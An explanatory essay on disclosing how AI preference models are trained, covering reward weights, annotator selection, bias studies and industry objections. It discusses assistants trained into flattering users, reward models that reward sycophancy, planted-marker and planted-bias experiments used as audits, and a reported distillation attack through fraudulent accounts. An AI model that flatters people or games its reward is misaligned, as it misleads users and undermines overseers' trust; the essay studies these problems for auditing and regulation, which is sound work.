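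OpenAI reorganised its account of intended behaviour around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to what people intend, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the assistant should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. If ChatGPT calls the woman's café plan brilliant just to please her, she can point to a published rule that it broke. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI similarly says it publishes the rules because they help people tell a fault from an intended feature.

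But OpenAI also calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation". It describes the results OpenAI wants, not how OpenAI trains models to produce them. It is usually up to three months ahead of the models' actual behaviour, and OpenAI admits that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. In new text quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but readers still can't tell from this whether OpenAI trains on approval.

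OpenAI does address objectives in one part of the Model Spec, where it says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does users no good. Thumbs-up clicks measure neither revenue nor time, so OpenAI could end up rewarding flattery without obviously breaking this promise.

The October version drops most of the style rules. This may make sense for a more capable model, but annotators' tastes probably affect tone a lot, and the public now has fewer published rules to compare the assistant's tone with. Outsiders can at least follow such changes because OpenAI publishes each version. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and regretted that the company had cut back guidance on loving humanity and being curious. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so readers don't learn what OpenAI wants in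 difficult cases. For instance, an example with a plainly hopeless business plan would do little to show how the assistant should respond to a plan for a café that might work.

Microsoft published a rulebook of its own in September, and Anthropic has its constitution for Claude, which Mowshowitz describes as more concerned with character than with rules. A constitution can also reveal something about training. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a language model grades answers by using written principles to compare them. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the model still has to interpret those principles, using whatever it learned from its training text. A reader can therefore know that the principles require honesty without knowing how the model scores a half-true compliment.

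### Instructions to annotators and graders

More specific instructions reveal more. In 2022 DeepMind asked annotators whether answers broke particular rules, such as a ban on offering financial advice. Anyone who read that rule could predict that an assistant trained this way would hesitate to tell the woman to borrow €40,000. The same year, OpenAI asked annotators to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne thinks annotators would have been unsure whether to apply company policy, their own views or those of the community. Anthropic mostly let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, so a reader would learn almost nothing from its instructions about how they chose.

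Both companies also discussed difficult cases with annotators in chat channels. A disclosure limited to the official instructions would omit the rulings made there, some of which may have mattered more than the instructions.

Small differences in wording can change people's choices. An annotator choosing between an answer that praises and one that lists risks might pick the praise if asked which she would rather receive, but the risks if asked which will look better in a year. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, ask whether paid annotators follow their instructions or fall back on their own values. Nobody can settle that by reading the instructions. A company that uses an AI grader should name the model as well as publish the rubric, since another model might apply the same rubric differently.

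### Annotators and their disagreements

Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. As an extension of the company, they try to choose as its staff would, and staff can overrule them. As a source of evidence, they tell the company something it may not know, such as whether a dose is safe or what most people find offensive. As an authority, they decide because they represent the public, and the company has agreed to accept their verdict.

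The meaning of a claim that "people preferred this answer" depends on how the company chose those people. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they tended to turn away annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If a company's staff like warm answers, annotators selected this way will probably like them too. That same year, Anthropic's researchers chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not select for agreement. Coyne reads this as treating the workers as a source of evidence.

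A company could select annotators who agree with it and then present its assistant's behavior as the public's choice. Coyne calls this kind of false credit misattribution and warns that it can make companies look less responsible for harm than they are. Publishing the rules for selecting, testing and removing annotators would expose this practice.

He recommends that companies stop collecting one overall preference and choose a role for each quality they want. The company can decide on style, since the assistant is its product. People who know the subject should judge questions of fact, and a representative group should decide whether the assistant takes sides in political controversies. In the café conversation, the company could choose the tone, but it would need people who know the trade to judge whether the rent is too high. If a company mixed these judgments in one dataset, it should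 say so in its disclosure.

Companies can also publish their annotators' demographics. Casper and colleagues report that roughly half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi and roughly half were aged 25 to 34, while 68% of Anthropic's were white. These figures, from 2022, help a reader see who was missing, but they don't show whether the annotators liked flattery.

The treatment of disagreement can matter as much as the choice of annotators. Suppose ten people compare the two café answers and six choose the praise. If the company trains on all ten choices, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is

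$$r_{\text{praise}}-r_{\text{risks}}=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.41$$

If the company takes a majority vote first, the training data contain a single win for praise, as if nobody had disagreed. Training on that pair keeps widening the gap between the two responses' scores until the rest of the data or the training settings stop it. A company could truthfully report that most annotators preferred the praise whether or not it took a vote. Coyne thinks a vote is usually acceptable when annotators stand in for staff or judge facts. But when the aim is to learn what a community thinks, a vote discards the finding, which is the 60–40 split.

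### The preference data

Statistics can show which answers annotators preferred, whatever the instructions asked for. A company could report, for example, how often annotators chose an encouraging answer over a critical one when a user described a personal plan. Figures by topic would help, because Lambert and colleagues ask whether training should treat choices about healthcare the same way as choices about food. Casper and colleagues also want companies to explain how they picked the examples and, if these came from a public product, how they kept out people trying to sabotage the data.

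Outsiders can do their own counts from published samples, but the samples have to be large. If a company published 1,000 random comparisons and 2% of them concerned personal plans, readers would have only 20 on that topic. If the flattering answer was preferred in 12 of those, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. A sample chosen by topic would be more useful, and a regulator could name the topics so that the company didn't pick only those that made it look good.

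Comparisons that annotators made on invented prompts are much easier to publish than users' conversations, which may mention debts or illnesses. Anthropic released comparisons from its early work in 2022, and Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI have released preference data and preference models. With a full dataset, researchers can train their own preference model and examine what it learned. But they can't assume that the data used to train the current ChatGPT or Claude would give the same result.

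### Reward components and their weights

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-developed proposal for disclosing an objective, the "reward report". In a reward report, a company states what it rewards and why it chose those measures, what it monitors without rewarding, any known failures, and how users can contest the system's behaviour. It also states whether it scaled several terms into a single reward and, if so, how it decided on the scaling.

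An invented example shows what a regulator could learn from the scaling but not from the other items. A company trains its assistant on a rubric, a model of annotators' preferences and a model of user ratings. Each scores the two café answers between 0 and 1.

| Component | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Annotator preference | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| User ratings | 0.3 | 0.9 |
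| Total with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Total with weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

With the first set of weights, the frank answer gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.69 and narrowly wins. With the second set, it clearly loses. The rubric and annotators are the same in both cases, so a disclosure of those items would be the same too.

The change needn't be that large. Suppose the rubric always counts twice as much as the annotators, and call the weight of user ratings $w$. The rubric and the annotators together favour the frank answer by 0.1 for each unit of weight they share, and the ratings favour the flattering answer by 0.6. The frank answer's lead is therefore

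$$0.1(1-w)-0.6w=0.1-0.7w$$

This reaches zero when $w$ is one seventh, or about 14%. Raising the weight of user ratings from 10% to 15% would change the winner but not a list of the components in order of importance.

Weights can also mislead if the reader doesn't know the scales. A company could record user ratings from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, cut their weight from 0.3 to 0.03 and get identical totals. A useful disclosure would therefore say how much each component's scores typically vary. It should also include $\beta$, the setting that limits how far training can move the assistant from the original model. Depending on $\beta$, the same small difference in score between two answers can make the assistant slightly more likely to give the higher-scoring one or almost certain to give it.

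A company that trains a single preference model on annotators' overall choices has no explicit weights for individual qualities that it could disclose. Coyne notes that a single reward still weights those qualities implicitly, so a regulator would have to ask for tests to estimate the weights.

Gilbert and colleagues want companies to keep these reports up to date, with a changelog of what changed and why. They corresponded with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and planned to improve with users' feedback, and wrote an example report for it. Their questions included whether Meta judged the chatbot by measures such as conversation length, how often the company would retrain it, and what output would make the designers take it offline. A changelog for GPT-4o would have recorded the signal from users' clicks that OpenAI added in April 2025.

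### Tests, queries and model weights

Developers usually test a preference model by checking how often it agrees with annotators' choices that it was not trained on. Lambert and colleagues put agreement at roughly 60% to 75% in the work they reviewed. A high figure shows that the model has learned the annotators' tastes, which may be bad. If annotators liked flattery, a preference model that favoured candour would do worse on this test.

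They suggest other tests, such as whether a score stays the same when someone rewords an answer without changing its meaning, how the model scores harmful text compared with neutral text, and whether odd strings of words get unexpectedly high scores. To test for flattery, a company could write a frank and a flattering answer to each of 500 business plans and report how often the model scored the flattering one higher. Researchers have run similar tests on public preference models.

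OpenAI published a set of tests with its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, but they are tests of the assistant rather than the preference model. Users should probably care more about tests of the assistant, since they talk to it directly. Tests of the preference model are better for finding the cause of a problem, and a company can run them before it trains an assistant on the scores. Lambert and colleagues add that outsiders can probe a closed assistant for faults but not a private preference model, which the company may reuse to train the next assistant.

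Query access to a preference model would let outsiders choose the tests. In *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, a 2023 post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert asked OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading company to offer researchers this access. He guessed that companies either expected no one to use it or feared that competitors would copy their models. Since then, no leading company seems to have opened the preference model behind its main assistant.

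A researcher with access would need to submit two answers to the same prompt, because a score is meaningful only in comparison with another. If the company combines several components, she would also need the score from each. Otherwise, she couldn't tell whether an answer containing praise scored higher because of the annotators or because of user ratings. The company would also have to keep old preference models instead of deleting them after training. Even then, the researcher would learn what the preference model favours, but not how much it changed the assistant.

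With a copy of the preference model's weights, she could run as many tests as she liked without the company watching. She could look for the internal features that raise a score, or train a small assistant on the scores and see which habits it picked up. Anyone else with a copy could do the same, or search the model for memorised personal data. She couldn't learn from the weights who the annotators were or whether the company gave the model 10% or 90% of the influence, but the company could disclose both in a page of plain text.

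### What companies publish now

The companies behind the best-known assistants publish statements of intended behaviour but little else on the list. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI named several kinds of reward signal but did not disclose their weights. Coyne's account of how OpenAI and Anthropic use annotators relies on papers from 2022, and the companies' practices may have changed since.

The broadest measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of about 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were among a middle group of seven that averaged 36.

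The fall in scores overstates the change in transparency because the researchers revised the indicators and made several harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The scores also depend partly on how much effort companies put into reporting. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six, including those for Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Companies that wrote their own reports tended to score considerably higher.

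The index covers some of the items on the list, such as the instructions that companies give to people who create training data. But it also covers energy use, security and much else, so a high total doesn't show that a company is open about preferences. Releasing an assistant's weights doesn't show that either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights, and they averaged 30 on the index. Companies that sell mainly to businesses were considerably more open than those that serve consumers like the woman with the café plan, even though a business customer can ask questions before it signs a contract.

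Asking companies directly seems to work. When the researchers first requested reports, for the 2024 edition, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But some disclosures later stopped, as when AI21 Labs reported the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its 2025 score was among the highest.

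## What inspection of preference models has found

Researchers have tested open preference models, whose weights are public. These tests are the best available guide to what a regulator would learn from access to the leading companies' closed models.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, examined ten open preference models that did well on RewardBench, a public benchmark of how often such models pick the better of two answers. Their method has four steps:

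1. Choose a question that brings out values and that one word can answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
2. List every token the model knows. Tokens are the words, word fragments and symbols from which a language model builds text, and these models know about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.
3. Submit each token as the answer and record its score.
4. Sort the tokens by score and read both ends of the list.

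The scores are all for answers to the same question, so they can be ranked meaningfully, although a single score means little by itself. The researchers also don't have to guess beforehand what a model might favour. But they need query access to the preference model, because the method depends on scores for a huge number of answers that no assistant would ever give. Studying the finished assistant is a poor substitute. When Christian and colleagues examined the words assistants were most likely to reply with, they mostly found common openings such as "The" and "A". They also searched for high- and low-scoring answers of several words, but that search requires the preference model's weights.

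The results differed even between two models from the same developer. The one built on Google's Gemma ranked "LOVE" first, while the one built on Meta's Llama ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma-based model ranked "blacks" near the bottom, among slurs and words for violent crimes. The Llama-based model ranked "homosexuals" second from last, among fragments of computer code.

Christian and colleagues suspect that safety training is responsible. If words for minorities appear mostly in answers that annotators rejected, perhaps because the answers were hateful, a preference model can learn to mark down the words themselves. The researchers couldn't confirm this because developers document their training data poorly. However, "Jews" appeared in some of the Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring answers to both the question about the greatest thing and one about the worst thing. This is more consistent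 with a learned penalty on the word in any context than with learned contempt for the group.

The researchers also compared the models' rankings with those of 12,515 users of EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. The users ranked "Black people" about 200th of some 7,500 topics, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, the models' rankings correlated with the users' at 0.29 on average and with one another's at 0.55.

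The users were volunteers who don't represent any particular population, and one-word answers are very different from ordinary chatbot use. A low score for "Black people" as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is gives good reason to test whether the model also scores advice to a Black café owner lower, but doesn't show that it would.

### Tastes that come from the underlying language model

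One preference model favours love and another favours freedom, mostly because developers built them from different language models. A regulator who noticed the difference might instead look for the reason in the annotators' choices.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, put 54 questions to the same ten preference models and compared how they ranked words from psychologists' lists for agency, such as "success", and communion, such as "friends". When a question asked for something good, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The difference was medium-sized, and it was already present in Gemma and Llama before anyone trained preference models from them.

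To test whether preference data could remove the difference, the researchers built preference models from a small Llama and a small Gemma and trained them on identical comparisons with identical settings. In training on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed early and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Other runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a different dataset. More data reduced the gap, and closing it seemed to take roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Preference models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons.

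A company could therefore publish every comparison its annotators made and still leave out part of what shaped the scores. It would also have to name the underlying language model, at the least. But the experiments covered agency and communion, so they don't show whether a preference for flattery can be inherited the same way.

### Opinions and stereotypes

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) asked whose opinions preference models reward. Elle had seven open models score every possible answer to questions from American opinion surveys, then converted the scores into shares. For example, scores of 1, 0 and 0 become shares of 58%, 21% and 21%. Elle then compared these shares with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

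How closely a model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, drawn from people's conversations with chatbots, the match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 out of 1. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was fairly similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 on the survey questions. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. Adding a prompt that described a particular group barely changed the result.

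A close match in these figures may partly reflect a model with no clear preference, since such a model gives every answer about the same share, which is never very far from the opinions of a divided group. Elle also collected most of the data in 2024, and the models are now old.

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 older and newer models, five of them in depth. One test offers two continuations of a sentence, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Of the 16 models built specifically to score answers, 12 scored the stereotypical continuation significantly higher for gender and 12 did so for occupation. None scored the contradicting continuation significantly higher in either category. For race, seven scored the stereotypical continuation higher and seven the contradicting one.

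An overall score can hide such a pattern. Skywork-8B, one of the most downloaded preference models, chose the stereotype in about 51% of pairs, which looks neutral. Converting the published figures for each category into percentages gives a different picture:

| Type of stereotype | Share of pairs in which Skywork-8B preferred the stereotype |
|---|---|
| Gender | 64% |
| Occupation | 58% |
| Race | 43% |
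| Religion | 40% |
| All pairs | 51% |

Across the 24 models with published RewardBench scores, higher-ranked models were much better at recognising safe and morally acceptable answers, and they avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often. But rank did not reliably predict whether a model avoided stereotypes about gender or occupation. If a company disclosed only an excellent benchmark result, a buyer could not rule out that its preference model favours men for some jobs.

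Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that tests of the same bias can give different results. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between otherwise identical sentences about men and women, yet it preferred the gender stereotype in about 67% of pairs on the other test. Results also varied with the prompt. In one set of moral choices, the highest-ranked of the five models picked the acceptable action 39% of the time with one prompt and nearly 100% of the time when the prompt included an explicit instruction. A company allowed to choose its own test and prompt could make a model look much better or worse, so a regulator should specify several of each.

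### How much reaches the assistant

All of these findings are about scores, which users never see. Christian and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that it was unclear how the biases they found would interact with the rest of training, including the penalty that keeps an assistant close to the original model. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not test the effect on assistants either.

Two experiments come closer by planting a bias and tracing its effects. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) started with pairs of job recommendations, one for an occupation held mostly by women and the other for one held mostly by men. They then switched a growing share of the comparisons so that the stereotypical recommendation won. Ordinary preference models learned the bias. The researchers used these models to score answers and trained assistants on only the highest-scoring ones,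 a method called rejection sampling. The more bias they had planted, the more often the assistants recommended jobs by gender. The assistants also began to recommend films by gender, without having been trained on films.

A repeat of the experiment used a preference model that adds up scores for readable criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty. This model learned much less of the bias. One criterion penalised treating people differently by gender, but none could represent which gender should get which job, so the model had little means of learning the stereotype.

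In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) planted a harmless preference instead and used full reinforcement learning. In 1% of the training examples, a document contained a rare marker, and the feedback favoured answers with a distinctive pattern, such as a short run of emojis. The preference models learned the link well, scoring the pattern about 0.5 points higher when the marker was present. In the finished assistants, the marker made the pattern only about 8% more likely on one dataset and 13% on the other.

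The researchers calculate that 17–23% of the planted preference survived, but this is not a general survival rate because it divides a change in the logarithm of a probability by a change in score, which have different units. The result also depends on how strong a penalty the company sets with $\beta$. The assistants were very small by current standards, and the preference clearly survived in some but was undetectable in others.

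Biases in preference data can therefore pass through a preference model into an assistant, even on subjects the data never covered. The strength of this effect varies too much to predict an assistant's behaviour from its preference model. An inspector who found that a preference model scored the praise for the café above the list of risks would still have to test the assistant, but she would know what to test for.

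### The case for testing only the assistant

If someone has to test the assistant anyway, inspecting the preference model may be unnecessary. A bias in the preference model harms users only if it reaches the assistant's answers, and a bias in those answers is just as harmful if it came from somewhere else. Outsiders can also test an assistant without asking a company to reveal any secrets.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, supply further support. They write about disclosing training data, but much of their argument applies to preference data. They point out that representative data are neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model, because developers can correct for flawed data during training. They also describe three fallacies, each of which is a gap that legislators overlook:

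- The specification gap lies between a law's aim and the information it demands. California's AB 2013 requires a summary of the data, but an auditor who wanted to know whether the data represented the public would need a large random sample or the whole dataset.
- The enforcement gap lies between a duty on paper and a duty that someone checks. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled food products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet regulators later gave up random sampling. AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any agency.
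- The impact gap lies between accurate information and better behaviour. When US law required labels to list sesame, more products reported containing it, because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty.

Transparency rules for preference models could easily fail in three ways. A law meant to prevent flattery might only require a company to report how many comparisons it collected. The company might give an inspector a cleaner preference model than the one it used. Or it might state on its website that its training "may favour agreeable answers" without changing that training.

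But these are mainly arguments against relying on written statements. Inspection is one way to close the enforcement gap, since an inspector with access to the preference model can check the company's claims about it. Shen and colleagues do not reject disclosure. They want legislators to match each disclosure to a clear aim, give an agency the means to check it, and design it for journalists, academics and non-profits who can interpret it for everyone else.

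Small effects of a preference model's bias are also hard to detect by testing the assistant. Suppose a flattering phrase appears in 10% of the assistant's answers, and a bias in the preference model raises this to 10.8%, an increase of the size that Chen and colleagues measured. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by counting, a tester would need about 23,000 answers from the assistant and another 23,000 from a version trained without the bias, which outsiders don't have.

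An assistant's answers alone also cannot reveal why it flatters people. Gaebler and colleagues had a Gemma model rank answers according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. They calculated how much weight each of 89 readable criteria carried in the rankings, and found that sycophancy raised an answer's reward. The same calculation gave sycophancy a weight near zero for a Qwen model and a negative weight for an OpenAI model. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could replace it with a penalty. All three assistants then changed their ratings of a text much less when a user claimed to like or dislike it, even for kinds of text they had not seen in training.

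In that experiment, the scoring rewarded flattery, which the published principles discouraged. A regulator who had tested only the assistant would have seen the flattery but not known which part of training to change.

### Combining the two

Inspection is most useful when a regulator runs the same cases through both the preference model and the assistant. With pairs of frank and flattering answers to business plans, for example, there are four possible results:

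| Preference model | Assistant | What the regulator could reasonably infer |
|---|---|---|
| Favours flattery | Flatters people | The scores are a likely cause, and the company should change them and test again |
| Favours flattery | Is frank | Something else in training offsets the scores, but the next assistant trained on them may flatter people |
| Favours frankness | Flatters people | The cause is probably another reward signal, the underlying language model or the system prompt |
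| Favours frankness | Is frank | These cases show no problem, though others might |

Testing the assistant alone can't distinguish the rows in which it behaves the same way.

Outsiders can answer some questions about training. Chen and colleagues designed their experiment as an audit of companies that promise not to train on customers' documents. The auditor uploads documents containing a marker, rewards answers that contain a chosen pattern, and later checks whether the marker makes the pattern more likely. On one dataset, the audit caught 67% of the assistants trained on customers' documents and wrongly flagged 10% of those that were not. A positive result would be correct 87% of the time if half the companies broke their promise, but only 43% of the time if one in ten did.

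The researchers think the approach could reveal other uses of feedback, possibly including training on thumbs-up clicks. But the planted examples made up 1% of the training data, and the signal disappeared below 0.1%. Reaching even 0.1% would be very hard with a chatbot that has hundreds of millions of users.

### What open models cannot show about closed ones

The open preference models are mostly small, and their ratings conflict so often that none can stand in for the one behind ChatGPT or Claude. It is unclear whether the leading companies' models would be more or less biased. They may be trained on far more comparisons, and training on more comparisons reduced the difference that preference models inherited from Llama and Gemma. But they are probably also much larger, and the difference between the underlying language models tended to grow with size.

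Lack of access to closed models also limits the study of open ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that preference models can reward the phrasing of familiar language models regardless of quality. The researchers think it plausible that preference models also favour the styles of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, whose answers appear in common preference datasets. They couldn't check this because they lacked the probabilities those models assign to words.

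Inspectors could also use those probabilities where a company has used direct preference optimisation. In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues scored tokens by the difference between Llama's and Gemma's probabilities, giving less weight to tokens that neither model would ever use. Among 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" came first and "Love" second from last, much as in the preference models built on Llama and Gemma. To do the same for a leading closed assistant, an inspector would need the probabilities of both the assistant and its original model, which only the company has.

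## The industry's objections and the replies

An inspector of a closed assistant would need comparisons, reward weights and probabilities that only the company has. Companies have several reasons for refusing to share them, but each reason is much stronger against some kinds of disclosure than others.

### Trade secrets

The fullest case for secrecy is xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which the company filed in January to block AB 2013, California's law on summaries of training data. xAI argues roughly as follows:

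1. A model is only as good as its training data, so developers spend heavily on data that their rivals lack.
2. A rival that learned the sources and sizes of xAI's datasets, and how xAI cleans them, could fill the gaps in its own training.
3. A trade secret loses its value once it is public.
4. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and California offers none.

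This argument also applies to preference data. xAI describes fine-tuning data as smaller but of higher quality, and says it requires more human work. Lambert estimates that even a small contract for human comparisons costs about $500,000. A company may also need months of trial and error to balance its reward signals, but a rival could copy the resulting weights in an afternoon.

xAI's evidence is thinner than its argument. It relies mostly on two witnesses' declarations and on court orders that kept AI training data confidential in other cases. In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he wrote that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it difficult to find that the company was likely to win.

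A footnote in xAI's motion also weakens its case. The company had already published a summary that it says reveals no trade secrets, and it worried that California might demand more. CAIDP, which supports the law, reports in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI are working to comply. Companies can evidently publish something general without giving away an advantage, so the dispute is about how much detail they should have to disclose.

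For reward weights, however, a company that protects its secret by publishing only a range can hide changes that matter. In the invented example with three reward components, raising the weight of user ratings from 10% to 15% made the flattering answer win, but a published range of "10% to 20%" would not show that change. The company could instead publish how often its combined rewards favoured the flattering answer across several hundred business plans. Readers would then learn what they mainly wanted to know, without the company revealing much to rivals about how to build the system.

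Trade secrecy is therefore a good reason not to publish exact reward weights, complete preference datasets or the preference model itself, but a weak reason to withhold test results, a description of the annotators, or the fact that training rewarded approval. For instructions and rubrics, the strength of the claim depends on the document. Experts may have spent months on a long rubric, but a one-line request for "helpful" answers has little claim to secrecy.

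### Copying by rivals

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic says the accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges, which the laboratories used to improve their own models.

DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 of these exchanges. In some of them, it had Claude grade answers against rubrics, so Claude served as a preference model for DeepSeek's training. Even a fraction of the 150,000 could be useful for this, since researchers have trained preference models on as few as 13,000 comparisons.

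Anthropic traced the accounts through IP addresses, request details and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It also uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips, so it has an interest in how people read them. But a rival could clearly train on another company's scores, whoever was behind these accounts.

The people running the accounts used Claude much as paying customers do, and they didn't need any document that transparency law had forced Anthropic to publish. Keeping the annotators' instructions secret would not have stopped them.

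Public query access to the preference model would be more dangerous, because rivals could collect the scores that shaped the assistant. They would probably do so quickly. Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

A cap on queries would prevent most copying, but it would also prevent some research. Comparing a frank and a flattering answer to each of 500 business plans takes 1,000 scores, which is far too few to train a good preference model. But ranking every one-word answer to a single question, as Christian and colleagues did, takes at least 128,000 scores. Those scores would be nearly useless to a rival, but a simple cap would block them too. The company could instead let researchers run their tests on its computers and take away only the results.

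The risk of copying is therefore a strong objection to giving the public query access, releasing the preference model's weights or publishing comparisons in bulk, but a weak one to written statements, small samples or test results.

### Gaming the score

Search engines and social networks have long kept their ranking formulas at least partly secret, because people who know a formula can tailor their content to it. A hotel that knows the formula can rise in the search results without improving its rooms.

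This objection assumes that someone outside the company gains by raising a score. With a preference model, often no one does, because the assistant writes the drafts being scored. If the woman with the café plan learned to phrase her question to get more praise, she would deceive only herself.

In some cases, people could exploit what is disclosed. If campaigners knew how much thumbs-up clicks counted, they could organise clicks for answers that favour their cause. Businesses could write web pages to suit an assistant that searches the web. Where an employer uses an assistant to rank job applicants, the applicants could imitate the style its training rewarded. Someone trying to get round safety rules could use query access to the preference model to look for harmful answers that still score well.

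Most of these people would need exact weights or many queries. A saboteur would learn little more from a general statement that user ratings count in training than from the thumbs-up button.

Companies can game a disclosure too. If a company knew which 500 business plans a regulator would use, it could train its preference model to favour frankness on those plans and leave everything else as it was. The regulator should therefore keep some of its test cases secret and replace them regularly.

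### Cost and constant change

Writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups, Perault argues in *AI Model Facts* that disclosure laws are costly to follow. The laws punish errors, so companies have to check everything they publish. A large company may have thousands of lawyers to do this, while a startup may have none and must take people away from its product. Different rules in fifty states would multiply the work. Perault concludes that disclosure laws can strengthen the largest companies.

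He gives no figures for the cost. xAI adds that it would have to trace and summarise the datasets behind every model it has released since 2022, and that this gets more expensive as models age.

Frequent changes make the problem worse. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days, so a long report on that model's rewards might have come out after the withdrawal.

Perault's own proposal shows that companies could manage a shorter document. Developers of base models would publish a fact sheet with each new model and update it when they knew of a material change or error. The sheet could list the training data's end date, the release date, the languages supported, the company's location, its terms of service and the model's results on standard benchmarks. The woman could work out from this whether the assistant's training data might cover a recent tax change, but not that the assistant had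 been trained on people's approval. Adding the line "trained partly on users' ratings" would cost almost nothing.

Perault would exempt startups that fine-tune someone else's model, because they don't know how the base model was trained. This exemption would leave a large gap for preference models, because preference training is part of fine-tuning. A startup could take an open model, train it heavily on thumbs-up clicks and disclose nothing about that training. Perault does accept that such companies could disclose facts they know, which surely include what they rewarded in training.

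Companies could handle constant changes to their models by keeping a dated log of the reward weights, which engineers have to enter before training anyway. A log costs much less than a new report for each change, and it would be more useful to anyone trying to explain why an assistant suddenly became flattering. Legislators could also exempt small companies from the larger duties, as California did in SB 53.

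Cost is a fair objection to requiring long, frequent reports or studies of preference data that a small company would have to commission. It isn't a good reason to reject a short statement, a log or a standard test, since a computer can score 1,000 answers quickly.

### Numbers that mean nothing to users

xAI also argues that its customers couldn't use the information in a training summary. They lack the expertise to judge a dataset, it says, and most care only about how well the product works.

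This objection is right about raw scores. If the chatbot displayed "1.2" beneath its praise for the café, the woman would learn nothing, and the preference model's weights would be even harder for her to interpret.

In extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Judge Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could evaluate a model better by reading a summary of its training data. But he added that further evidence might show the summaries to be of limited use.

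xAI claims that the same information is worthless to consumers and a "roadmap" for rivals. Both could be true, since an expert can use what a layperson can't. But newspapers, universities and consumer groups also have experts, who could explain the information to everyone else. xAI overlooks them when it says that only competitors are likely to benefit.

xAI would rather publish tests of the finished model. It already reports on political bias and on how its models respond when someone asks for a wrong answer. Ordinary users can understand such results more easily than a list of datasets. But auditors looking for the cause of an assistant's flattery would still need more.

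### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Whether a disclosure law survives depends largely on how strictly a court reviews it. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards:

- Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that dictate what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
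- The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test applies to "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures that are not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass.

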